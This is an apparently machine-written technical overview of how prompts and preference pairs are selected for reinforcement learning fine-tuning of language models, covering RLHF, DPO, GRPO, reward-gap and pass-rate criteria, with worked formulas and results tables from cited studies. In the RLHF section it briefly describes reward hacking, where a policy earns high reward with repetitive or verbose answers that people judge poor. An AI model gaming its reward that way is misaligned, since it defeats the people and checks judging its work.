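# Data selection criteria for reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

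## How reinforcement learning uses data, and what a selection criterion measures

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a stage of language model training that follows pretraining on a large body of text and, usually, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written examples. Developers give the model a prompt (a question or task), let it produce one or more answers, score each answer, and adjust the model's parameters to make the better-scored answers more likely. Each complete answer is called a rollout. The model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for any rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which here are answers.

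Data selection is the choice of which prompts, answers and comparisons go into reinforcement learning fine-tuning. Supervised training works through a fixed set of examples, but a model in reinforcement learning generates much of its own training data and has to generate it afresh as it changes. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) collect measurements in which generation takes roughly 70% to over 90% of the time in a training step. In their own measurements, on a workload with shorter answers, it took 49%, rising to 58% when the answers contained long reasoning. Developers also pay people to write reference answers or compare outputs. A developer who could tell in advance which samples were worth using would save a good deal of time and money.

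*DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a platform for comparing selection methods, separates the signal a method computes from the intervention it makes. The same signal can be used for several interventions. For example, a score for each rollout can be used to decide whether the rollout stays in the batch, or only how heavily it counts. Most of the disagreement over data selection is about the signals and what they measure. What a signal measures depends on how training turns data into updates, which happens in two different ways.

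### Learning from preference pairs

Some qualities of an answer, such as tact or clarity, have no automatic test, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline, usually called RLHF, which relies on such comparisons. The supervised model produces two answers to a prompt, and an annotator (or, in a cheaper variant, another AI model) marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The two marked answers form a preference pair. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, typically a pretrained language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that gives a single number for each answer.

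To get from marks to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x. Then the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% with a reward gap of 1, and 95% with a gap of 3. It depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change it. The developers fit the reward model by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all pairs, where y_w is the chosen ("winning") answer and y_l is the rejected one.

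This model assumes some noise in annotators' choices. When two responses' rewards differ by 1, even a careful annotator will prefer the response with the lower reward 27% of the time.

Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning trains the policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The reference policy, π_ref, is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from it. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those in its training pairs. A policy that moves too far from the reference can start reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways that fail the intended task. Liu and colleagues mention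 repetitive and verbose answers that score well but that people judge to be poor.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and then divides by a constant Z(x), so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

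r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is hard to compute because it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels. The remaining term is the implicit reward, β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference policy's. DPO puts this term into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs.

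If β is 0.1, and training has made the chosen answer twice as probable as it was under the reference policy and the rejected answer half as probable, the implicit rewards are about +0.07 and −0.07, a gap of 0.14. For a gap of 1, the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's would have to grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In a long answer, small changes at each word can produce a shift this large, because the answer's probability is a product over all its words.

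DPO already contains a mild form of data selection. In its gradient (the direction in which training moves the parameters), each pair has the weight σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)), where r̂ is the implicit reward. At the start the policy equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. The weight then falls for pairs that the policy ranks as the label does and rises for pairs that it ranks the other way. This is sensible when the labels are correct, because training concentrates on the pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. But for a given gap in implicit reward, the weight is the same whether the policy or the label is wrong, so it also rises for mislabelled pairs that the policy ranks correctly, when it should fall. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a widely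 used dataset in which a reward model had scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the policy's implicit reward favoured the right answer by 5.5. That implicit gap gives the pair a DPO weight of about 0.996, near the maximum of 1.

### Learning from a verifier

Answers in mathematics and code can often be checked automatically, which makes the reward model unnecessary. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. The verifier compares the final answer with a reference answer, or runs a test suite, and accepts or rejects the rollout. Liu and colleagues note that this reward is less noisy than human preference, but acceptances may be rare, so the difficulty shifts to finding answers that earn any reward. A verifier also checks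 only a narrow part of what makes an answer good.

An update needs a baseline as well as a reward: training should make an answer more likely only if it did better than expected. PPO, the algorithm that most early RLHF systems used, estimates the expected reward with a second network of about the same size as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) removed that network. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and takes the group's average reward as the baseline. The advantage of rollout i, the number that determines how hard the update pushes its probability up or down, is

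A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

DeepSeekMath used groups of 64 and a trained reward model for the scores. RLVR uses the same arithmetic with a verifier's ones and zeros.

If the verifier accepts 2 rollouts in a group of 8, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each accepted rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each rejected one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The two large positive advantages balance the six small negative ones. Other splits give the following values.

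| Accepted rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted rollout | Advantage of each rejected rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected |

(Implementations differ slightly. The course documentation of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, works the even split with the sample standard deviation, which divides by 7 instead of 8, and so arrives at ±0.94.)

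In the top and bottom rows, every rollout has the same reward, so every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Gholipour and colleagues call such a group degenerate. It uses its full share of generation compute, but its rewards contribute nothing to the update. This motivates much of the literature on prompt selection.

The algorithm partly determines how much the remaining prompts influence the model. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* describes the group's standard deviation as a measure of how far a prompt's sampled answers disagree, largest at an even split and zero when they all agree. GRPO divides by this standard deviation. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, which shrinks the advantages in the example to +0.75 and −0.25, so the same prompt with the same rollouts has less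 influence on the model.

If the reference answer in the example is wrong and the two accepted rollouts contain the same mistake, the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58. Training then pushes the policy toward the mistake and away from the other six rollouts, some of which may be right. The formula does not account for whether the reference answer is correct, so any method that searches for large advantages would favor a group like this one.

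### Where the choice can take place

Developers can select data at several points in the process, and the timing determines what information they have when they choose and which computation they can still avoid.

Developers make the earliest data selection before training begins, when they choose prompts. They score a pool of prompts once, keep a subset and train on it. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) call this offline pruning in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity*. The subset is easy to reuse, but the scores describe a model at one moment and can go out of date as training proceeds.

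The developer can also select prompts before each batch by predicting which ones the current policy will learn from, then generating rollouts only for those prompts or giving them a larger share of the rollouts. A coarser version changes the mixture of domains, for instance toward logic and away from mathematics, and samples prompts at random within each domain. Selecting before generation saves the compute that the skipped rollouts would have used, but it requires a prediction, usually based on the results of earlier rounds.

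Selection after scoring requires no prediction because the rewards are known. A method can drop individual rollouts or whole groups, or keep them all and change their weights. This doesn't reduce the compute used to generate the current batch, but Gholipour and colleagues point out that it can still save compute overall if the model needs fewer steps to reach a given quality. Of the 80 methods for making rollouts more efficient in their tables, they classify 17 as choosing prompts and 5 as choosing among finished rollouts.

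Preference pairs commonly come in a fixed dataset, and the developer decides which pairs to keep. A developer who builds the dataset must first choose which two of several sampled answers to pair.

The last choice is which data to label, where the budget limits people's time rather than computation. In RLVR, *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) separates training-efficient methods, which filter out samples the model would learn little from, and annotation-efficient methods, which try to use fewer reference answers. In RLHF, the equivalent problem is choosing which comparisons to send to annotators. Liu and colleagues also consider which annotators to send them to, since some are more reliable than others. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) treats the RLVR version as an allocation problem. In each round, the policy generates rollouts for a batch of prompts, and the method obtains reference answers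 for some of them. The other prompts receive pseudo-labels, which are answers inferred from the model's own rollouts and counted as correct. The share of prompts given reference answers, averaged over the whole run, must stay under a fixed limit.

A developer selecting training prompts that already have answers can, at least in principle, trust those answers. A developer deciding which prompts to buy labels for has to estimate which of the model's own answers are wrong, and a score that works well for the first task may be of little use for this one.

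### Three meanings of quality

Work on all of these stages speaks of finding "high-quality" data, and the phrase covers three properties that need not go together.

A sample is informative if the current model can still learn something from it. It is correctly labelled if its mark, reference answer or verifier decision is correct. It is representative if it resembles the tasks the developers want the model to do. A sample can have some of these properties and lack others. An arithmetic problem that the model always gets right is correctly labelled but uninformative for that model. A hard problem with a misprinted answer key may seem highly informative because two of eight rollouts are marked correct, but training on it would reinforce an error. A well-checked logic puzzle of the right difficulty can be informative and correctly labelled but still be a poor choice for training a model to summarise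 medical records.

The distinction is older than RLVR. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) wanted to speed up supervised training by skipping wasteful examples. They observed that methods which pick hard examples tend to select ones that are noisy or barely relevant to the task, while methods which pick easy examples keep selecting ones the model has already learnt. They instead selected points that were learnable, worth learning and not yet learnt.

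Label correctness, informativeness and representativeness also behave differently over time. A label's correctness does not depend on the model, but a sample's informativeness does. Yu and colleagues list among the main lessons of their survey that an estimate of a sample's value holds for a model of a given ability. DeepSeekMath gives a small example of samples losing value as the model changes. It compared a model fine-tuned on correct answers sampled from the initial model with one fine-tuned on correct answers sampled from its own current version. The two did about equally well early on, but fresh samples gave a clear advantage later, when the current model had moved away from its starting point. Representativeness depends only on what the developers want, not on the model or the label, and it can suffer when selection works well by other standards. Yu and colleagues warn that too much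 emphasis on high-value samples may weaken learning on rare kinds of task.

In preference learning, the first two properties are inherently in tension. Liu and colleagues give a formula for the Fisher information of a comparison, which measures how much a reward model can learn from it. Apart from a factor for how much the two answers differ, it is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the annotator prefers one of them. This is greatest when p is one half, where the label is also least dependable. The GRPO standard deviation is the square root of the same expression, with p as the share of accepted rollouts. The tension takes another form there because a deterministic verifier gives the same verdict every time. A wrong reference answer therefore leads to a prompt that the model seldom solves rather than to noisy verdicts, which makes it hard to distinguish from a difficult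 prompt with a correct answer.

### The signals in use

None of the common signals measures any of these properties directly. Each is a proxy for one of them, or at most two.

The reward gap is the difference in reward between the chosen and the rejected answer. A wide gap under a separate reward model suggests that the label is right, while a narrow gap under the implicit reward suggests that the policy has yet to learn the pair. The pass rate is the share of a model's rollouts on a prompt that the verifier accepts. It is a proxy for informativeness because it determines the GRPO advantages. Signals of statistical fit compare the behavior of the reward or gradient on a sample with what developers would expect from useful training data. One such signal, in *Beyond Solvability* (2026), multiplies a task's room for improvement by the rise in reward that early training produces on it. These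 signals are proxies for informativeness and, if the standard of comparison comes from the target tasks, also for representativeness. Agreement is the share of rollouts that reach the same final answer, and it is a proxy for correctness when there is no reference answer. Model confidence, computed from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its own answers, serves the same purpose.

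Methods use agreement and confidence in opposite ways. Some select prompts on which the model is confident, to get reliable pseudo-labels, while others select prompts on which it is uncertain, either because they want informative prompts or to find where a paid label would help most. Neither use is obviously wrong, but the score alone does not show when to prefer one over the other.

*DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a software framework for RLVR with few labels. When a pool of prompts has no reference answers, its selector ranks the prompts by the model's uncertainty and obtains labels for a small number spread across the ranking. It uses those labels to set the cut-off points, because the ranking alone doesn't establish what a position in it means. It then decides which prompts to leave out, which to train on with pseudo-labels and which to send to an annotator.

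## Choosing preference pairs by the gap in reward

A preference pair has two reward gaps. The explicit gap is r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l), the score a separate reward model gives the chosen answer minus the score it gives the rejected one. The implicit gap is the same difference computed with the policy's implicit reward, and it measures how far training has moved the policy toward the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Developers who select by explicit gap usually keep pairs with large gaps, while some who select by implicit gap keep pairs with small ones.

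### The case for large explicit gaps

Preference labels are often wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports noise estimates for public preference datasets ranging from minor to nearly 50%, where labels are little better than chance. Rechecking hundreds of thousands of pairs by hand is impractical, but the gap in reward between the two answers can help identify which labels to trust. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that an annotator picks the lower-reward answer falls from 27% at a gap of 1 to 0.7% at a gap of 5.

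Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Less is More* that noisy labels shrink the fitted model's parameters toward zero. They treat each label as determined by the true reward gap plus a random error. As the error grows, the label depends less on the answers, so the best-fitting parameters get smaller. If the labels were pure chance, the best-fitting model would score every answer the same. Errors seldom flip the label of a pair with a large true gap, so training on such pairs counteracts the shrinkage.

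*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses this rule. The chosen answer must be basically correct, the rejected answer must have definite flaws, and the gap between them must meet a minimum. For each instruction, the pipeline then keeps the four remaining pairs with the widest gaps, using no answer more than twice.

### The case for small implicit gaps

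The argument for small implicit gaps comes from the DPO gradient. Write Δ for the implicit gap. The loss on one pair is −log σ(Δ), and its derivative with respect to Δ is −σ(−Δ). By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

−β σ(−Δ) · [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)].

The bracket gives the direction of the update, and σ(−Δ) is the pair's weight. The weight is 0.5 at a gap of 0, 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.047 at a gap of 3. A pair that the policy already separates by 3 therefore has less than a tenth of the weight of a pair it does not separate, though both take the same compute to process. If the labels are right, dropping the wide-gap pairs should lose very little.

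Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, built a selection method on this argument. They computed each pair's implicit gap with a DPO-trained Llama 3 model, using its supervised checkpoint as the reference. They kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps and used them to train a reward model based on Gemma 2 2B and, with DPO, an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. They tested the reward model on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, and the Tulu 3 model on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of a baseline model. The table gives RewardBench accuracy and AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' preference for long answers, both as percentages.

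| Dataset (pairs) | Reward model: smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All data | DPO: smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (385,000) | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
| Skywork (77,000) | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback (61,000) | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.41 | 17.53 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow (100,000) | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.74 |

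The selected pairs beat a random tenth of the data in all eight comparisons, by 1.3 to 4.0 points for reward models and by about a point for DPO. For reward models, they beat the full data only on SHP. For DPO on Skywork, even a random tenth beat the full set, so part of the selected pairs' apparent gain over the full set there comes from training on less data.

The Skywork reward model's accuracy on reasoning also fell sharply, from 83.5% with the full set to 61.4% with the selected pairs. A random tenth of the set gave 63.4%, which suggests that most of the drop came from using less data, though the selection did not prevent it.

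Accuracy on Skywork varied little with the models used to compute the gap, ranging from 74.9% to 75.9% across three model pairs. Choosing the longest tenth of the preference pairs gave only 73.0%, so length alone doesn't explain the result, although the answers the method selected were longer than average. On SHP, accuracy peaked when the method kept 15% of the data. Computing the gaps, selecting the subset and training on it took 83 minutes on Skywork, compared with 126 minutes for training on the full dataset.

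The experiment is only loosely connected to the derivation, for two reasons. The weight σ(−Δ) depends on the model being trained, which gives every pair a weight of one half at the start of DPO. Qi and colleagues also measured the gaps with a different model, so they assumed that pairs that are hard for one model are hard for another.

The second reason is the treatment of negative gaps. The weight keeps rising as the gap becomes more negative. Qi and colleagues set negative gaps aside in the derivation because they see them as a sign of inverted preferences, which good data should not contain. But their method ranks pairs by signed gap, so the negative ones come first. If a tenth of a dataset has negative gaps, the selected subset consists entirely of pairs on which an already aligned model disagrees with the label. These disagreements include both model errors and annotation errors.

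### Alignment potential

The two rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same pair. If both gaps are 5, a developer who wants large explicit gaps keeps the pair, and one who wants small implicit gaps drops it. If both gaps are 0.2, the first developer drops the pair and the second keeps it.

Huang and colleagues resolve this by going back to the RLHF objective. At its optimum, the implicit reward equals the explicit reward up to a constant for each prompt, so the two gaps must be equal. The explicit gap is then a target and the implicit gap is the policy's present position. What matters is the distance still to go, which they call alignment potential:

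alignment potential = |explicit gap| − |implicit gap|.

Both pairs in the example score zero because the policy's implicit reward gap is already as large as the reward model's explicit gap. A pair with an explicit gap of 5 and an implicit gap of 0.2 scores 4.8.

The score uses absolute values to handle mislabelled pairs. The mislabelled pair from the previous section had an explicit gap of 6.2 and an implicit gap of −5.5. With signed gaps, its score is 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average signed score, so it ranks at the top of the list. With absolute values, its score is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3, so it is excluded.

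If the reward model had been right and the policy wrong, the numbers would have been identical, so the method would also have discarded a pair that was especially useful for training the policy. Taking absolute values assumes that when the reward model and the policy strongly disagree, the label is too doubtful to use. Huang and colleagues tested this assumption by selecting the top 10% of pairs under each score and asking GPT-4 to judge them again. GPT-4 agreed with the labels notably more often on the pairs chosen with absolute values.

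For their main selection experiment, they took datasets of model answers to UltraFeedback prompts, scored by a reward model called ArmoRM, and kept the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000. They trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on these pairs with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. Alignment potential beat either gap alone on every benchmark. Compared with a random 40%, it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, by 4.7 and 7.1. It also came first when they replaced ArmoRM with another reward model, and when they trained Gemma with DPO.

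In a further test, the model wrote new prompts and answers, and the method selected 10,000 pairs from them to add to an initial 10,000. For Llama trained with SimPO, adding these pairs gave a length-controlled win rate of 43.8%, compared with 35.8% for adding 10,000 ordinary UltraFeedback pairs. With DPO, the win rates were 42.8% with the selected pairs and 42.7% with the ordinary ones, so the benefit of the selected pairs in this test depended heavily on the training algorithm.

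Huang and colleagues also prove that always training on the pair with the largest distance to go reaches a given error in less than half as many steps as uniform sampling. The proof uses the true reward, so it applies to an error-free reward model, not to the score they use in practice.

DPO's implicit gap is zero for every pair before training, so Huang and colleagues substitute SimPO's implicit reward, which is β times the average log-probability per token. The factor β also sets the weight of the implicit gap relative to the explicit gap in the score. As β approaches zero, the score ranks pairs by the explicit gap alone, and as β grows, it ranks them increasingly by how small the implicit gap is. The theory doesn't determine β, so a developer has to tune it.

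### When a large implicit gap is a good sign

Several researchers prefer pairs with *large* implicit gaps, which is part of a wider dispute over whether models learn more from easy or hard pairs. Deng and colleagues train a small model with DPO on a random sample of the data, then use it to compute implicit gaps for the whole dataset. For pairs outside the sample, a large positive gap means that the label fits the pattern of the labels in the sample. The implicit gap is then evidence that the label is correct, much like the explicit gap, so selecting small gaps would favor pairs whose labels are less likely to be correct.

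In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the influence of each preference pair, meaning how closely its gradient aligns with the gradient on held-out preferences. They split 5,000 training pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each third. The low-influence third made the model worse at telling chosen from rejected answers in test data, the high-influence third led to overfitting, and the middle third worked best. Influence rose with the implicit reward gap (correlation 0.67 on a small Llama model), so pairs with the smallest gaps would tend to fall in the low-influence third.

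*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues on theoretical grounds that DPO converges faster on pairs with large gaps in both reward and policy probability, provided that the two gaps agree. The paper compares upper bounds on convergence under a simplified policy, which is weaker evidence than a measured speed-up.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) helps explain why small gaps can mislead. It shows that if annotators prefer the first answer with probability q, the best implicit gap for that pair, meaning the one that minimises the DPO loss, is log [q / (1 − q)]. If 95% of careful annotators prefer the first answer, the best gap is 2.94. If a random 20% of the labels are then flipped, q falls to 0.77 and the best gap to 1.21. If annotators split evenly, the best gap is zero, however long training lasts.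 So when a developer measures gaps with a fully trained model, as Qi and colleagues did, a small gap may mean either that the model hasn't learned a distinction or that the labels don't contain one.

I would expect the small-gap rule to work best on clean data and with gaps from a model early in training.

### Building pairs from many samples

Developers now often make their own preference pairs instead of selecting from existing ones. They sample several answers to a prompt from the policy, score them with a reward model, and pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. This gives the widest explicit reward gap available among those answers, and it works well with five samples per prompt.

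Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that when they paired the highest-reward answer with the lowest, results fluctuated or fell as they went from 5 to 200 answers per prompt. To find out why, they treated the rewards for each prompt as roughly normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and picked out seven answers: the lowest, the highest, and those nearest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. They trained each of four base models on each of the 21 possible pairings, 84 models in all, and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

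Rejected answers worked best at a reward of μ − 2σ, rather than at the minimum. Pairing them with chosen answers at μ + 2σ did best in most cases, and gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points above the usual method with five samples. Narrow gaps did badly, with the pairing of μ + 2σ and μ + σ giving 34.6%. A follow-up on the same model with 400 samples per prompt shows how the effect varies.

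| Position of the rejected answer | Win rate, chosen = highest | Win rate, chosen = μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |

When the chosen answer is the highest-scoring one, a rejected answer scoring anywhere from two standard deviations below the mean (μ − 2σ) to the mean (μ) works about equally well. Avoiding the lowest-scoring answers seems to matter more than hitting μ − 2σ exactly. This is consistent with the recipe Xiao and colleagues recommend, which takes the highest-scoring of all the samples as chosen and the lowest-scoring of five random ones as rejected. For normally distributed rewards, the lowest of five is on average only about 1.2σ below the mean, while the lowest of 200 is about 2.7σ below. With this recipe, drawing more samples generally improved results.

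Their explanation is that the lowest of many samples is an outlier. Pairs of the highest- and lowest-reward samples had the lowest training loss of the six pairings they tracked but not the best results, which suggests overfitting. They add that the loss flattens when the reward gap is wide, leaving little to learn. However, the DPO loss uses the policy's implicit rewards, not the reward model's scores, so this argument holds only if the policy also separates these pairs easily. The low training loss suggests that it does.

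*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses the same trade-off for training reward models. In its simplest case, the chosen answer is the best of N samples and the rejected one is a fresh random sample. Let F(y) be the share of answers that score no higher than y. When each answer is rare, the paper's formula for the learned reward is approximately (N − 1) log F(y) plus a constant. A larger N therefore makes each comparison more decisive. The learned gap between an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the median is 4 × log(0.9/0.5) = 2.35 for N = 5, and 28.8 for N = 50.

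But a larger N also narrows the range of comparisons. With N = 5, half of the chosen answers come from above the 87th percentile of reward, and with N = 50, half come from above the 98.6th. The data then contain few comparisons between middling answers. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller N when generating answers is the bottleneck.

A minimum gap has a similar drawback. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum from 1 to 5 rating points cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The average rating of the rejected answers fell from 3.70 to 0.92, while that of the chosen answers stayed between 5.8 and 6.0. A threshold that works on one dataset can also fail on another. *ξ-DPO* (2026), which reduces the weight of pairs whose gap exceeds a set cut-off, reports that a cut-off suited to a dataset with wide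 gaps sharply degraded a model trained on one with narrow gaps, to the point that its output became repetitive.

### Errors in the reward model

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device. Selecting the pairs with the largest gaps makes the model's errors worse. A measured gap is the true gap plus an error, and the pairs with the largest measured gaps disproportionately have large positive errors. If true gaps and errors are both normal with mean zero and equal variance, a measured gap of 6 corresponds to a true gap of 3 on average. Deng and colleagues note the same skew but consider it useful because it offsets the shrinkage that noise causes. Their argument works for random errors, but a reward model that consistently overrates long answers will give wide gaps to pairs that teach the policy to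 be long-winded.

The size of the reward gap depends heavily on the model used to measure it. On UltraFeedback, explicit and implicit gaps were only weakly correlated, and some pairs with large positive implicit gaps had strongly negative explicit ones. Pairs chosen for the widest gap under one strong reward model were often ambiguous under another with a similar benchmark ranking.

Some work from 2026 moves away from ranking pairs by the raw gap. Ordinary DPO uses the direction of a preference but not its strength, so *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds the strength to the loss as a margin adjusted for uncertainty. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) looks for pairs whose DPO update provably improves the final evaluation objective, instead of pairing the answers with the highest and lowest implicit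 rewards. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) separates picking the best answer from building training pairs, though a single score is often used for both. A score that picks the best answer well may not produce good training pairs, because DPO trains only on the pairs.

Deng and colleagues combine reward gaps from several sources instead of relying on one. They convert each gap into a probability that the preference label is right, then combine the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Two sources at 0.9 give a combined 0.99, while one at 0.9 and one at 0.2 give 0.69, so a single doubtful source can move a pair down the ranking. Training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback by this measure beat training on all of it by 3 to 8 points on AlpacaEval 2, across Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The formula assumes that the sources' errors are independent. Two reward models trained on the same preference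 data may share a bias, and their agreement would then raise the combined probability too much.

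## Choosing prompts the model solves some of the time

When a verifier supplies the reward, every answer earns 1 or 0, so developers can't rank prompts by finer differences in reward and use the pass rate instead. They usually train on prompts that the model solves some of the time and skip those it always or never solves.

### The variance argument

Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a rollout on a given prompt. The reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p). The variance is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5.In GRPO, a group of G rollouts produces an update only if it is mixed, with at least one acceptance and one rejection. All G rollouts pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the group is mixed with probability

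1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With G = 8 responses per prompt, the probability that a group contains both correct and incorrect responses is 0.99 when the model's success rate p is 0.5, but only 0.34 when p is 0.05. About two-thirds of the groups for the harder prompt therefore provide no learning signal.

The variance also limits the size of the update. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) shows that the size of the average GRPO gradient on a prompt is √(p(1 − p)) times a second factor, which measures how far the direction that makes accepted answers more likely differs from the direction that makes rejected answers more likely. The table gives the chance of a mixed group and the value of √(p(1 − p)). The values for 99%, 95%, 90% and 80% are the same as for 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%.

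| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group, G = 8 | Chance of a mixed group, G = 16 | √(p(1 − p)), as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 20% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 44% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 60% |
| 20% | 83% | 97% | 80% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | 100% |

These numbers are a strong reason to avoid prompts at the extremes but a weak reason to aim for exactly 50%, since any pass rate between 20% and 80% gives at least four-fifths of the maximum. They also leave out the second factor, which varies with the prompt and the model, so two prompts with the same pass rate can differ in learnability, the amount by which more training would raise the reward. Mahrooghi and colleagues describe their analysis as a simplified intuition, not a full account of training.

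### A bound on improvement

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, connect variance to how much the policy can improve. They start from the same exact solution of the RLHF objective as DPO. With a binary reward, the best policy multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by e^(1/β). The KL divergence between the starting policy and the best one is then

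log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β,

and Bae and colleagues give p(1 − p)/(2β²) as a lower bound on it. The divergence is zero at p = 0, where there are no accepted answers to make more likely, and at p = 1, where there is nothing to fix. They summarise the result as a lower bound on expected policy improvement, although the formula measures the distance to the best policy and not the gain in reward.

The supposed bound is an approximation that works when β is large. At p = 0.5 and β = 1, the divergence is 0.120, slightly below the bound of 0.125. At the same p and β = 0.1, the divergence is 4.3 and the bound is 12.5. With β = 0.1, the divergence itself peaks near p = 0.1, because a small β allows a large change in the policy and a low pass rate has more room to rise.

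Variance is still the right criterion for small changes. Multiplying the odds of success by 1.1 raises a pass rate of 50% by 2.4 points but a pass rate of 5% by only 0.5 points. Reinforcement learning makes many small updates, so the argument supports picking prompts by their *current* pass rate at each step. It does not show whether training on hard prompts improves the model more over a whole run.

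Bae and colleagues tested the rule on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model that they had first fine-tuned on 1,100 worked solutions. Each training step used 16 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. To filter the problems, they generated rollouts, dropped problems whose pass rate fell outside a chosen band, and kept drawing new ones until the batch was full. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

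| Pass rates kept | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All (ordinary GRPO) | 26.3% |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9% |

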